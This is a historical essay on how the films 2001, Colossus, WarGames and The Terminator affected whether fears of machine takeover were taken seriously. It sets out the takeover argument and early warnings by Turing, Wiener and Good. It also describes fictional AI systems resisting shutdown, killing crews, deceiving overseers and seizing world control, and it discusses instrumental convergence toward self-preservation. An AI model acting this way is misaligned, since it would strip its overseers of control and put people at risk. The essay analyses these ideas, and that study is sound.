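# How science fiction films affected whether fears of machine takeover were taken seriously

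## What is the fear of machine takeover, and was it tied to science fiction before these films?

The fear of machine takeover is the worry that machines more capable than people could gain control against human wishes and keep it. This fear is older than the electronic computer, and since the 1950s mathematicians and computer scientists have voiced it as well as novelists. But the public took much of its picture of dangerous AI from four films: *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew; *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which a defence computer seizes power over the world; *WarGames* (1983), in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war; and *The Terminator* (1984), in which a defence network tries to exterminate humanity.

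Researchers and journalists have often mentioned these films to dismiss the fear of machine takeover as fantasy. People who explain the fear expect this reaction. The first entry in *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for lay readers, is a definition, and the second is "Sounds a lot like science fiction." Whether the films are to blame for that reaction depends partly on what the fear was, and how people regarded it, before 1968.

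### The argument

As an argument, takeover concern has premises, and a critic can accept or reject them one at a time.

1. People may build machines far better than any human at all intellectual work.
2. Such a machine may pursue a goal that differs from what its makers or users wanted.
3. Whatever the goal is, staying switched on and gaining resources will usually help the machine reach it.
4. So the machine would have reason to resist human control, and since it is the more capable party, it may succeed.

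The machine in the first step is a superintelligence. It would have to outdo the best physicist at physics and the best lawyer at drafting a contract. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because it beats everyone only at arithmetic.

The second step concerns a misaligned goal. An early example comes from Wiener (1960), the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he imagined a bottle factory running on a program for maximum productivity. Unsalable bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machine follows its instructions exactly, but they leave out something the owner cared about. Wiener also warned that if the rules for winning a war game differ from what the country wants, a machine that learns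 strategy from such games might produce a policy that wins on points but destroys the country.

The third step, called instrumental convergence, is the claim that very different final goals give a capable agent the same intermediate aims. A machine that proves theorems and a machine that sells theatre tickets both need to stay plugged in to do their jobs, and both could probably do them better with more computing power. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put the claim strongly in 2008, writing that without special precautions an advanced AI will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes him and objects that he turns every AI, however well designed, into a psychopath. The objection has some force against a claim about every AI, but Omohundro makes an exception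 for special precautions. The disagreement is therefore over how hard those precautions are to devise, which instrumental convergence alone doesn't settle.

None of the four steps involves hatred. A machine could harm people out of malevolence, because it hates them, or out of indifference, because they stand in the way of some other goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrated indifference to the economist Bryan Caplan with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It doesn't hate anybody, but human bodies contain atoms it could use. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but complained that the rest of Yudkowsky's first premise had too much jargon for him to say whether he agreed. It makes sense to keep the parts of the argument separate, since a person can evidently accept some of them without accepting the conclusion.

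### Who said it outside fiction

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He already tied this prospect to fiction, referring listeners to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) for what it would look like. Butler's characters destroy their machines because they fear the machines will evolve into their masters. In another warning that year, quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing said that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that the species would still "feel greatly humbled".

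Turing's remark is closer to a forecast than to an argument. He predicted that machines would become more intelligent than people and take control, but he said little about why they would want control or come to have it.

Wiener lectured on the subject to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, and his article appeared in the journal *Science* the following May. He pointed out that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs could already beat the people who had programmed them. He granted that people could in principle understand everything such machines do, but he worried that a machine that acts faster than its operators can follow might do its damage before they know that they ought to switch it off. He also thought people want contradictory things from an intelligent servant, since complete intelligence and complete subservience "do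 not go together".

The best-known early statement is by the British mathematician Irving John Good, whom Stanley Kubrick later consulted about *2001*. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine, now called a superintelligence, as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

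Good found it curious that people made this point so seldom outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." In a note on the paper, he traced it to talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. *Good 1964*, from flyingpenguin, reproduces both the passage and the note.

By this definition, a machine that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at design, but the definition doesn't fix how fast or how cheaply the machine can improve on itself. Good had tried to fill that gap a little earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He began with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reckoned that engineers could match a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it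 to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop "explosively", by which he meant far faster than ever before in any field. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but bet against it, and he guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early and mentions docility only as a proviso, so it would be wrong to call him a prophet of doom. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist, complained in *Technological Singularity* that Good had caught the essence of the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. That is fair to the 1965 passage but a little unfair to Good, who had already raised the danger in 1959. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes him saying that year that the explosion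 might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

The same timeline roughly supports Good's remark about science fiction. Before 1965 it lists only a handful of non-fiction works, including an 1863 essay by Butler, Turing's talk and Good's own papers, alongside a play and a novelette about disastrous robots. Its compiler calls it incomplete, and it omits Wiener, so the count is weak evidence. By 1966 similar scenarios were appearing in both fiction and non-fiction. That year Dennis Feltham Jones published *Colossus*, the novel behind the 1970 film, about superpowers in an arms race for superintelligent computers, and a writer named Cade argued in non-fiction that such a race would end with a machine dictatorship over the whole Earth.

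### "Just science fiction", before Kubrick

People outside the field had already noticed that the fear of machine takeover was associated with fiction. In *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a review of stories about computers for a trade magazine, Ascher (1962) traced the machine that turns on its makers from *Erewhon* through Ambrose Bierce's murderous chess automaton to a metal brain of 1926 that builds giants to conquer the world. She thought the theme had faded among writers by then, partly because so many had adopted Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbidding robots to harm people. Several newer stories dealt with something closer to a misaligned goal, such as the confusion on a computer-run railway after someone omits a seemingly minor detail from the program.

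Ascher suspected that the public was more worried than the writers. Her evidence was one editorial in a local newspaper, whose author asked who but a science fiction writer would venture to predict the future of computers, then reassured readers uneasy about a machine takeover that "one can always pull out the plug". *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview with Wiener, who died in 1964, opens with the question of whether the idea of computers with humanlike brains is "just science fiction". Asked whether computers might someday get the upper hand, Wiener replied that there was definitely that danger if people failed to take a realistic attitude, and he attributed the danger essentially to intellectual laziness.

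So a journalist could use the phrase without having seen HAL, the computer in *2001*. But in these years people usually dismissed the worry because they believed that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. Wiener wrote that many people had "pooh-poohed" the dangers for this reason. Good called the belief a cliché of computing symposia that was useful for explaining existing machines to newcomers but was beginning to wear thin. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) repeated it to the readers of *Fortune*, writing that a computer's conclusions follow logically from the data and program that people feed into it.

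The computer scientist Arthur Samuel stated the belief most sharply in *Science*, four months after Wiener's article. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Wiener had illustrated his case with fables of genies and a sorcerer's apprentice, so the word "genie" sounds slightly mocking. Samuel's argument is a reasonable reply to the fear of a machine that wakes up and turns malevolent, but a weak reply to the bottle factory example, in which the program the owner asked for ruins him.

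Dismissal by association means rejecting a claim because it resembles a work of fiction, without examining its premises. Samuel did not do this, but someone who said only "that's just *Erewhon*" would be doing it.

### The giant brain

Few Americans read *Science* or listened to the BBC, but they did read newspapers, which had been calling computers brains since February 1946. That month, the US Army unveiled ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic calculating machine, at the Moore School of Engineering in Philadelphia. In a dramatic demonstration, ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in a second and computed the path of a shell in 20 seconds, less than the 30 seconds the shell would have taken to land.

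In *ENIAC*, Martin (1995) collected 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947 and sorted the nouns, adjectives and verbs in their headlines. This method, called content analysis, involves counting and coding what a defined set of articles or images contains. "Brain" and "robot" recurred. One Philadelphia paper wrote that the ENIAC computer "Thinks Faster than Einstein", the *New York Post* wrote that it "Won't Mind the Baby - Yet", and the *Los Alamos Times* called it "a mathematical Frankenstein".

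ENIAC's makers objected almost at once to the brain comparison. The War Department cautioned that the machine did not replace original human thinking, and John Mauchly, one of its two inventors, repeated the point to the *Baltimore Sun*. The physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tested ENIAC, wrote to the London *Times* to criticise its headline "An Electronic Brain". Martin found that the press kept calling computers brains into the early 1960s.

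By then the computer industry was also fighting the image, for commercial reasons. The historian Charles Yood, whose research in IBM's archives is the subject of Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, describes a full-scale public relations campaign that included testimony before Congress. The campaign was aimed at the fear that electronic brains would destroy jobs. That fear is different from the fear of takeover, but the slogan that machines merely obey could answer both, since an obedient machine would not replace a clerk's judgement or rule over the clerk.

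Robert S. Lee's "Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution" (*Public Opinion Quarterly*, 1970) reports a survey of Americans taken in 1963, five years before *2001*. Lee found two attitudes toward computers, one that saw them as beneficial tools and another that saw them as awesome thinking machines with something like a life of their own. A person's position on one did not help predict their position on the other, so the same respondent could find computers both useful and unnerving. According to Martin, the statements behind the second attitude included the claims that computers can think as a human being thinks, that they make you feel machines can be smarter than people, that there is no limit to what they can do, that "electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening", and that they stagger the imagination.

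The four films did not produce that attitude. Martin credits the press, which is plausible but not proved. She worked from headlines in the personal papers of two computer pioneers, which had survived as evidence in a patent lawsuit. Those headlines and Lee's interviews are 17 years apart. One of Lee's statements also used the newspapers' phrase "electronic brain", so he may have prompted some of the unease he measured. None of the five statements mentions control. They come close to the first step of the takeover argument but don't address the other steps.

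Martin reports that surveys in 1971, 1981 and 1991 still found a significant number of people who saw computers as awesome thinking machines. Other survey answers from the period suggest more everyday worries. In Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), 92% of adults agreed that nobody can escape the influence of computers, almost the same share as in the 1971 survey. But only 37% thought that computers dehumanise society, down from 54%. The fall is weak evidence that opinions changed, because a computer magazine ran the later survey and its respondents may have been friendlier to computers than the general public.

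### Three claims to test

The complaint that films discredited takeover concern runs together three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One claim is that people used the films to dismiss the worry. Quotations can establish this if the speaker names or clearly alludes to a film and rejects the worry because of it. A scientist who mentions *The Terminator* and then gives a technical objection is not dismissing the worry because of the film. Quotations can show only that such dismissals happened, and measuring how often would require a content analysis.

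Another is that the films caused people to discount the worry, which quotations cannot show. The best evidence would be a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign respondents different texts or images and compare their answers. For instance, half might read an article on AI risk with a picture of a killer robot, and half the same article without the picture. Polls from before and after a film are weaker evidence, because much else changes in between. Surveys also need separate questions about fear and belief, since a film could leave its audience more frightened of machines but less willing to treat the danger as real.

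The last claim is that the films misstated the worry. The evidence for this is the films themselves, which can be compared with the four steps by checking whether the machine is a superintelligence, what its goal is, who gave it that goal, and whether it kills out of malevolence or indifference. A film could misstate the worry badly without changing anyone's mind.

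## What do the four films show, and who helped to make them?

Three of the four films are about an American defence computer that controls nuclear missiles. In the oldest, *2001*, the computer runs a spaceship, so it endangers only the people on board. In all four films, people give the computer its first powers, usually because they expect it to be more reliable than a human being.

### HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968)

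The HAL 9000 computer runs most of the systems aboard *Discovery*, a ship on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and HAL controls the equipment that keeps three hibernating crew members alive. According to *Learning about the Future from 2001*, by the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram, HAL can also talk, read lips, play chess, recognise faces from sketches, evaluate the crew's psychology and predict when electronic parts will fail. HAL claims that the 9000 series is "foolproof and incapable of error".

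HAL also knows that officials have found a black monolith on the Moon that sent a radio signal toward Jupiter. The officials have hidden this from Bowman and Poole. Bowman finally learns of it from a recorded briefing by an official, Heywood Floyd. The study guide Shmoop quotes Floyd's explanation that only HAL has known during the voyage, "for security reasons of the highest importance".

The conflict starts when HAL wrongly predicts that a part in the ship's antenna will fail. The astronauts find nothing wrong with the part, and HAL blames human error. The two men shut themselves in a pod, where they think HAL can't hear them, and discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole while he is working outside the ship, turns off life support for the three sleeping crew members, and refuses to let Bowman back in after he goes out to recover Poole's body.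 HAL gives its reason in dialogue posted by the University of Illinois: "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it." It adds that it knows about the plan to disconnect it and can't allow that.

Bowman gets in through the emergency airlock and takes HAL's mind apart piece by piece. HAL tries to talk him out of it, admitting to "some very poor decisions" and assuring him that its work will return to normal, in lines quoted in Shmoop's *2001*. USC's *2001*, an essay from the University of Southern California, describes HAL sinking into a childlike state and reciting lines from its first demonstration before it stops working. HAL has no part in the film's ending, in which Bowman goes on to Jupiter alone and is transformed by whatever sent the monolith.

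The film never settles why HAL kills. HAL says that it is protecting the mission, but in a memo of August 1966, printed in the BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'*, Kubrick called "a psychotic computer" one of the main themes of the story. In a draft of the script, excerpted in Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick*, a second HAL tells Bowman while he is disconnecting the first that he is doing the right thing because the first has "become dangerously unreliable". Kubrick left this exchange out of the finished film.

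The best-known explanation comes from the sequel, *2010* (1984), which Peter Hyams directed without Kubrick. In dialogue reproduced by IMDb, HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, says that "HAL was told to lie". He explains that a secret order from the National Security Council gave HAL full knowledge of the mission and instructed it to reveal nothing to Bowman or Poole. The order conflicted with HAL's purpose of handling information accurately and hiding nothing. HAL became trapped in what Chandra calls an H. Moebius loop, a hazard of "advanced computers with autonomous goal-seeking programs".

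Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote *2001* with Kubrick, suggested a similar explanation. According to Shmoop, he thought HAL went insane because it had to lie to the crew and also had a duty to protect them. But audiences in 1968 heard only that HAL had known a secret. From that film alone, a viewer could reasonably conclude either that HAL had gone mad or that it had coldly decided to put the mission first.

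### Kubrick's advisers

In a September 1965 memo, which the BFI also reproduces, Kubrick told his colleague Roger Caras that the production badly needed "a mad computer expert" to advise on dialogue and jargon. He asked whether IBM could lend someone from its English staff.

Kubrick consulted I. J. Good, among other experts, and Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine came out that same year. Virginia Tech, where Good later taught statistics and which holds his papers, says that HAL "presumably owed much to the mind of Jack Good", which is an inference. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* says only that Kubrick consulted him about aspects of computing and artificial intelligence. Good's paper was about a machine that designs better machines, which HAL never does.

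More is on record about Marvin Minsky, who helped to found the field of artificial intelligence and later its laboratory at MIT. In an interview recorded in 2011, Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, he recalled that Kubrick first visited him while touring laboratories to find out whether computers could draw the film's displays. Kubrick decided that human animators were better, then invited Minsky to the studio. The main question Minsky remembered was whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. He answered that their voices would be very good, but "I doubt that they'll understand what they're saying very well."

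Minsky also had little chance to shape the plot. In *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*, he said Kubrick wouldn't tell him what it was, so he knew little about HAL except that the film would have an intelligent machine in it. But David Stork, who edited a book comparing HAL with real computers, wrote in a tribute after Minsky's death that only Kubrick and Clarke had more influence on the film's vision of computing. The BBC's *How 1984's The Terminator predicted our AI fears* even credits Minsky with HAL's name, which is hard to reconcile with his own account of how little he knew. Minsky was recalling events from more than 40 years earlier, but people seldom play down their part in a famous film. None of these accounts credits Good or Minsky with the idea that HAL should kill.

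Wolfram traces HAL's abilities mainly to IBM, which was working on voice recognition, image recognition and computer chess. He notes that HAL's boast about its record could almost have come from IBM's marketing. But IBM avoided saying that computers could be smart and stressed that they would do what people told them. HAL contradicted that message, and Kubrick worried that the company would feel "swindled". Caras replied that IBM would not mind as long as the film did not link its name to the equipment failure.

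Science Friday's *50 Years Ago* reports that hundreds of people walked out of the film's premiere in April 1968 and that the first reviews were harsh. The wordless final section baffled audiences most, according to SF Encyclopedia's *2001*, and Clarke's novel, which explains it, did not appear until about three months later. HAL's story is much easier to follow. The film cost $10.5 million and eventually took in $146 million, and Wikipedia's *2001* records that it became the highest-grossing film of 1968 in North America.

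Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* (2023) describes HAL's calm refusal as a shock to audiences used to robots that were stronger than they were intelligent. That is plausible for cinemagoers, but readers of science fiction had less reason to be shocked, because murderous thinking machines had appeared in stories for decades, as Ascher's 1962 review had already shown.

### Colossus in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970)

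Daniel Crevier, a historian of AI quoted by the BBC, contrasts HAL, a badly programmed computer that goes wrong, with Colossus, which becomes a godlike new form of life. Colossus came from D. F. Jones's 1966 novel, which James Bridges adapted for the director Joseph Sargent. In the novel, the US government gives a supercomputer control of its entire defence machinery. The computer becomes sentient, joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and makes humanity choose between surrender and nuclear annihilation.

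The film keeps this outline. USC's *Colossus* describes a long, wordless opening in which the machine's creator, Dr Charles Forbin, switches it on and irrevocably gives it control of America's missiles. At a press briefing he boasts that more than 100,000 remote sensors and communication devices let it monitor electronic transmissions worldwide. Forbin's team has sealed the computer off to prevent enemy tampering, so nobody can unplug it either. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a designer's analysis of the film's technology, finds the inability to unplug it the plot's one unbelievable element. It also points out that Colossus can launch the missiles but at first cannot aim them.

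Colossus soon announces that there is another system, which turns out to be Guardian, a Soviet defence computer. The two machines ask to communicate. They begin with multiplication tables, reach calculus in less than an hour, and then develop a language that only they can understand. Forbin tells the president that the printouts contain a new statement about gravitation and that science seems to be advancing "hundreds of years within a matter of seconds". The audience has to take his word for it. Sci-fi Interfaces complains that the characters mostly talk about the machine's intelligence and the film seldom demonstrates it.

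The two governments become alarmed and cut the link. Colossus demands that they restore it, and missiles are launched. The Soviet side tries to reconnect Guardian but is too late, and a missile destroys a Siberian oil complex. The machines then merge and give orders to both countries. They hold Forbin captive, monitor him with cameras and microphones, have him build them a voice, and order the execution of people who disobey or are no longer needed.

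Forbin tries again. He persuades the computer that he needs privacy with a mistress, and a colleague, Dr Cleo Markham, plays the part so that she can carry messages between him and his team. USC notes that Forbin and the computer negotiate how many times a week he may have sex. Meanwhile, the team secretly tries to disarm the missiles. The computer lets them believe the plan is working, then detonates warheads in their silos as punishment.

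In the closing broadcast, the machine calls itself World Control and announces that it will prevent war, as its makers intended. Its terms are "Obey me and live, or disobey and die." It tells Forbin that he will come to love it, and he answers "Never!" This is the only one of the four films in which the machine wins.

Earlier stories had shown people reaching for the switch too late. Hipple (2020), in *Encounters with Emergent Deities*, recounts Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954), in which engineers connect all the computers of 96 billion planets and ask whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," the machine replies, and the man who turned it on leaps for the switch. *Colossus* differs mainly in that the switch is missing for ordinary political reasons, since two rival governments each wanted a deterrent that the other couldn't disable.

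The USC essay calls the film's warning so obvious and implausible that it is "disarmingly ineffectual". It also describes as strange that the president is so complacent and that nobody blames the scientists. A critic could make these two complaints about the human characters and still take the danger from such a machine seriously.

### The WOPR in *WarGames* (1983)

In *WarGames*, which Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes wrote and John Badham directed, the humans fail first. The film opens in a missile silo, where two officers receive an order to launch and one can't bring himself to turn his key. The order was a test, and enough other crews fail it that officials replace them with a computer, the WOPR, which until then has repeatedly simulated nuclear wars and learned from the results.

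The conflict starts when a high-school student, played by Matthew Broderick, challenges the machine to a game of "global thermonuclear war", believing that he is breaking into a computer company. As the public broadcaster KQED puts it, nobody has told the defence network they are "just playing". The WOPR fills the command centre's screens with imaginary Soviet missiles and keeps playing after the boy hangs up. When he asks it whether this is a game or real, it replies, "What's the difference?"

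Once the staff realise what is happening, they can't simply turn the machine off, because the computers in the silos would treat a shutdown as a sign that an attack had destroyed headquarters, and would launch. So the boy, working with the machine's designer, Stephen Falken, has it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that good players always draw. It then runs through every nuclear strategy it has, finds no winner, and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". It stops trying to launch the missiles and offers a game of chess.

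The WOPR resembles the war-gaming machine that Wiener warned about in 1960. It doesn't want power or wish anyone harm, and it is the only one of the four machines that changes its mind.

### Skynet in *The Terminator* (1984)

James Cameron wrote *The Terminator* in a Rome hotel in 1982, after losing his first directing job, on *Piranha II*. Most of the film is a chase. In 2029, human survivors of a nuclear war are about to defeat an army of machines. Skynet, the computer that leads the machines, sends a robot with human flesh over a metal skeleton back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor before she can conceive John, the resistance's future leader. The resistance sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her. Reese becomes John's father and dies fighting the robot, which Sarah crushes in a hydraulic press. She drives away pregnant, knowing that the war is still to come.

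The film reveals very little about Skynet. The BBC counts only two uses of the name and quotes the few lines from Reese that contain nearly everything the audience learns about it. Skynet was a new defence computer, "Hooked into everything. Trusted to run it all." People say it "got smart". Then it saw everyone as dangerous, "not just the ones on the other side", and chose extermination in a microsecond.

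Reese's account is hearsay, since he was born after the war began and is repeating what "they say". He doesn't mention Skynet hating anybody or anyone trying to switch it off. The attempted shutdown comes from the sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), in which a reprogrammed robot describes it. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, takes over strategic defence from humans and learns at a geometric rate. On 29 August it becomes self-aware, and "in a panic, they try to pull the plug". Skynet fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the counter-attack will devastate the United States, and three billion people die.

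The BBC calls these fundamentally different accounts. On its reading, Skynet overinterprets its programming in the first film, when it counts everybody as a threat, but acts out of self-interest in the sequel. Reese's wording gives some support to this reading of the first film. A defence computer's job is to sort people into threats and non-threats, and "not just the ones on the other side" suggests that Skynet sorted them wrongly. But Reese never mentions programming, and a machine that sees people as a threat might well be worried about its own safety. The 1984 film therefore supports either reading, and only the sequel gives Skynet a clear motive of self-defence.

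Expectations for the first film were low. Arnold Schwarzenegger, who played the robot, told a friend that it was "some shit movie". Cameron expected two bigger science fiction films, *Dune* and *2010*, to do far better than it at the box office. Bangor University's *The Terminator at 40* (2024) reports that the film opened in 1,012 American cinemas on 26 October 1984 to mixed reviews and earned more than $9.7 million in ten days. A *New York Times* review quoted in TechSpot's *The Terminator at 40* called it a "B-movie with flair". The film eventually earned $78.4 million on a budget of about $6.4 million.

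Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher who was then reviving work on neural networks (programs loosely modelled on the brain), enjoyed the film, according to a *New Yorker* profile quoted by the BBC. He took Skynet for a neural network and was pleased to see the technology "portrayed as promising".

### How Skynet replaced HAL

Seeing Kubrick's *2001* as a child set Cameron on the path to becoming a film-maker, and both the BBC and Bangor University take the red eyes of his robot as a tribute to HAL. But the BBC also says that Skynet replaced HAL as the dominant image of AI gone bad, and Reason's *The Terminator* (2024) says that for people who know pop culture, artificial intelligence has "long been synonymous with Skynet". Both articles are about *The Terminator*, so their writers had some reason to play up its importance, and neither article counts how often people mention each machine.

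There are good reasons to believe them, though. Skynet appeared on screen more often than HAL. Reason counts six films and a television series for Skynet, while HAL returned to the cinema once. Cameron also combined the out-of-control computer with the killer robot, which earlier films had mostly kept separate. HAL is a voice and a red lens, but Skynet's robot has a metal skull, which picture editors still use to illustrate articles about AI.

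The timing of *2010* may also have mattered, because it reached cinemas within weeks of *The Terminator*. In *2010*, the White House is to blame for HAL's crimes, and HAL sacrifices itself to save a crew. That made HAL a less convenient villain than Skynet, which nobody had excused.

As Skynet became a byword, people combined its two origin stories. Reason, for example, describes a military AI that achieves sentience, perceives humanity as a threat and attacks. The perceived threat comes from Reese's speech in the first film, and the self-awareness comes from the sequel. People who mention Skynet today therefore probably mean this combined story, which no single film tells.

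### The four plots

| Film and machine | What people built it to do | What control they gave it | What starts the conflict | What happens when people try to stop it | How the film ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL | Run a spaceship and help its crew reach Jupiter | Most of the ship, including life support | HAL makes a wrong prediction while hiding the mission's purpose, and two astronauts discuss disconnecting it | It kills four of the five crew members, but Bowman disconnects it | Bowman travels on alone and is transformed |
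| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), Colossus | Defend the United States and prevent war | American nuclear missiles, with no way to unplug it | It finds its Soviet counterpart, and the two governments cut their link | It fires a missile, executes opponents and detonates warheads in their silos | The merged machine rules the world in the name of peace |
| *WarGames* (1983), the WOPR | Simulate nuclear wars, then replace the crews who launch missiles | American nuclear missiles | A student starts a game that the machine plays as a war | A shutdown would trigger a launch, so they teach it that nobody can win | It calls off the attack |
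| *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet | Run American defence | The entire defence system | It decides that all people are a threat | Nobody tries to switch it off in this film. Survivors fight its robots, and it sends one back in time. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds the failed shutdown | Sarah Connor destroys the robot, but the nuclear war is still to come |

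## How did AI researchers speak of takeover between 1968 and the 1990s?

AI researchers talked about machine takeover fairly openly in the years just after *2001* and *Colossus*. Some thought it a serious possibility. The others usually objected that the machines were too weak or that it was too early to tell, and they didn't mention the films. The fullest evidence dates from 1970 to 1973, so it can show how researchers reacted to HAL and Colossus, but it predates the WOPR and Skynet.

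### Minsky's forecast in *Life*

In November 1970, *Life* magazine published Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. The robot, whose makers spelled its name Shakey, understood about 100 words of written English. Darrach described watching a scientist type an order to push a block off a platform. Shakey checked one room after another until it found the platform, which was too high for its wheels. It pushed a ramp against the platform, closed a small gap between the two, rolled up and pushed the block off.

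Darrach also interviewed Minsky, who had advised Kubrick on *2001*. Minsky told him that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human and be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. He said it would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that.

Darrach first thought he had fallen for "a clever piece of science fiction", but he put Minsky's forecast to other AI researchers instead of dismissing it because it sounded like science fiction. Many of them thought the timetable wishful and asked for 15 years, but by Darrach's account all agreed that such a machine would come.

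Darrach's article contains most of the argument that machines could take over. Minsky's colleagues at Project MAC, a computing laboratory at MIT, expected that a computer able to design a better computer would start an endless series of improvements, much as Good had argued. People could give a supercomputer ethical rules, but an autonomous machine might write a program that overrode them, and Darrach pointed out that this would not require any "computer malice". A machine in charge of nuclear defences might also come to put its own efficiency ahead of its ethical duties, which would be a misaligned goal.

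Only instrumental convergence is missing, and Minsky didn't need it because he expected people to hand over power themselves as they came to depend on computers. He thought a country couldn't simply unplug a machine that ran its economy or defences, because that would be like cutting off its food supply and would leave it at the mercy of the Russians. Forbin's government is in much the same position in *Colossus*, which had come out that year, but neither Minsky nor Darrach mentions the film. Minsky said that once computers had control, "we might never get it back", and that with luck they might keep people as pets.

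Many other computer scientists regarded talk of computer autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla". Darrach described most of these sceptics, perhaps unfairly, as engineers preoccupied with hardware. He didn't report that any of them blamed science fiction.

The accuracy of the quotations is uncertain. Minsky later insisted that Darrach had misquoted him, and both Crevier and Pamela McCorduck recorded his complaint in their histories of AI. Darrach made careless errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". In her memoir, *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) credits the remark about pets to Edward Fredkin, also at MIT, and says he made it more than forty years earlier. But Minsky could easily have made the same joke, since he and Fredkin were colleagues.

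Minsky may also have said these things without quite meaning them. Before the science writer John Horgan interviewed him in 1993, a former associate warned Horgan about Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and advised him not to use any such remark unless Minsky said it three times (Horgan, 2026, *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*).

### The Serbelloni conference

In June 1972, ten men met for five days at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, to discuss what machine intelligence might do to society. The Rockefeller Foundation, which owned the villa's conference centre, paid for the meeting. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the event from archives in New York and London.

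The organiser was Donald Michie, a former Bletchley Park codebreaker who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University. Six of the others worked for American institutions: John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence"; Cordell Green of Stanford; John Alan Robinson of Syracuse University; Peter Will of IBM; and Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Takayasu Ito came from Mitsubishi Electric in Japan and Peter Landin from Queen Mary College in London. Michie had invited the tenth man, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, as a "lay assessor".

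Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, came too. Michie insisted that she was a "bona fide member" of the conference, but the villa's director, William Olson, counted her among the wives, and Green left her out of his written outline of the meeting. Olson thought the group badly needed some "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers".

Michie chose the reading mostly from his own circle. He included Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine, the only one that starts from a machine far beyond human ability. He also included a paper by McCarthy and Patrick Hayes on philosophical problems in AI and one by Green on answering questions by proving theorems, though neither discusses social effects.

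Two other papers did bear directly on the subject. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT, had just argued in *Science* that society shouldn't rely on computer scientists to protect it from computers. Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had worked with Michie at Edinburgh, had written about the social implications of intelligent machines and thought the most important questions concerned the ethics of responsibility. Gregory didn't attend, but Michie had used his paper to persuade the foundation to pay. Powell notes that Michie passed over a good deal of relevant work, including Wiener's 1960 article.

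On the first day and again on the last, Michie gave the participants a questionnaire. It asked them when machines would match adult human intelligence, on a scale from five to fifty years, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". Green's outline lists the dangers that they discussed:

- People might lose freedom by transferring decisions to machines.
- They might lose control because they could no longer understand complex systems.
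- Autonomous networks that ran cities might disregard human values.
- Computers might help "political megalomaniacs", or help democracies to become tyrannies through better detection, persuasion and coercion.
- Countries might enter a cut-throat competition in machine intelligence.

The second and third items come closest to concern about takeover, but both describe people coming to depend on something they don't understand, rather than a machine that wants power. The group was also unsure whether some outcomes were dangers. Green recorded the prospect of people merging with computers into "mixed societies" as "controversial as to whether good or bad".

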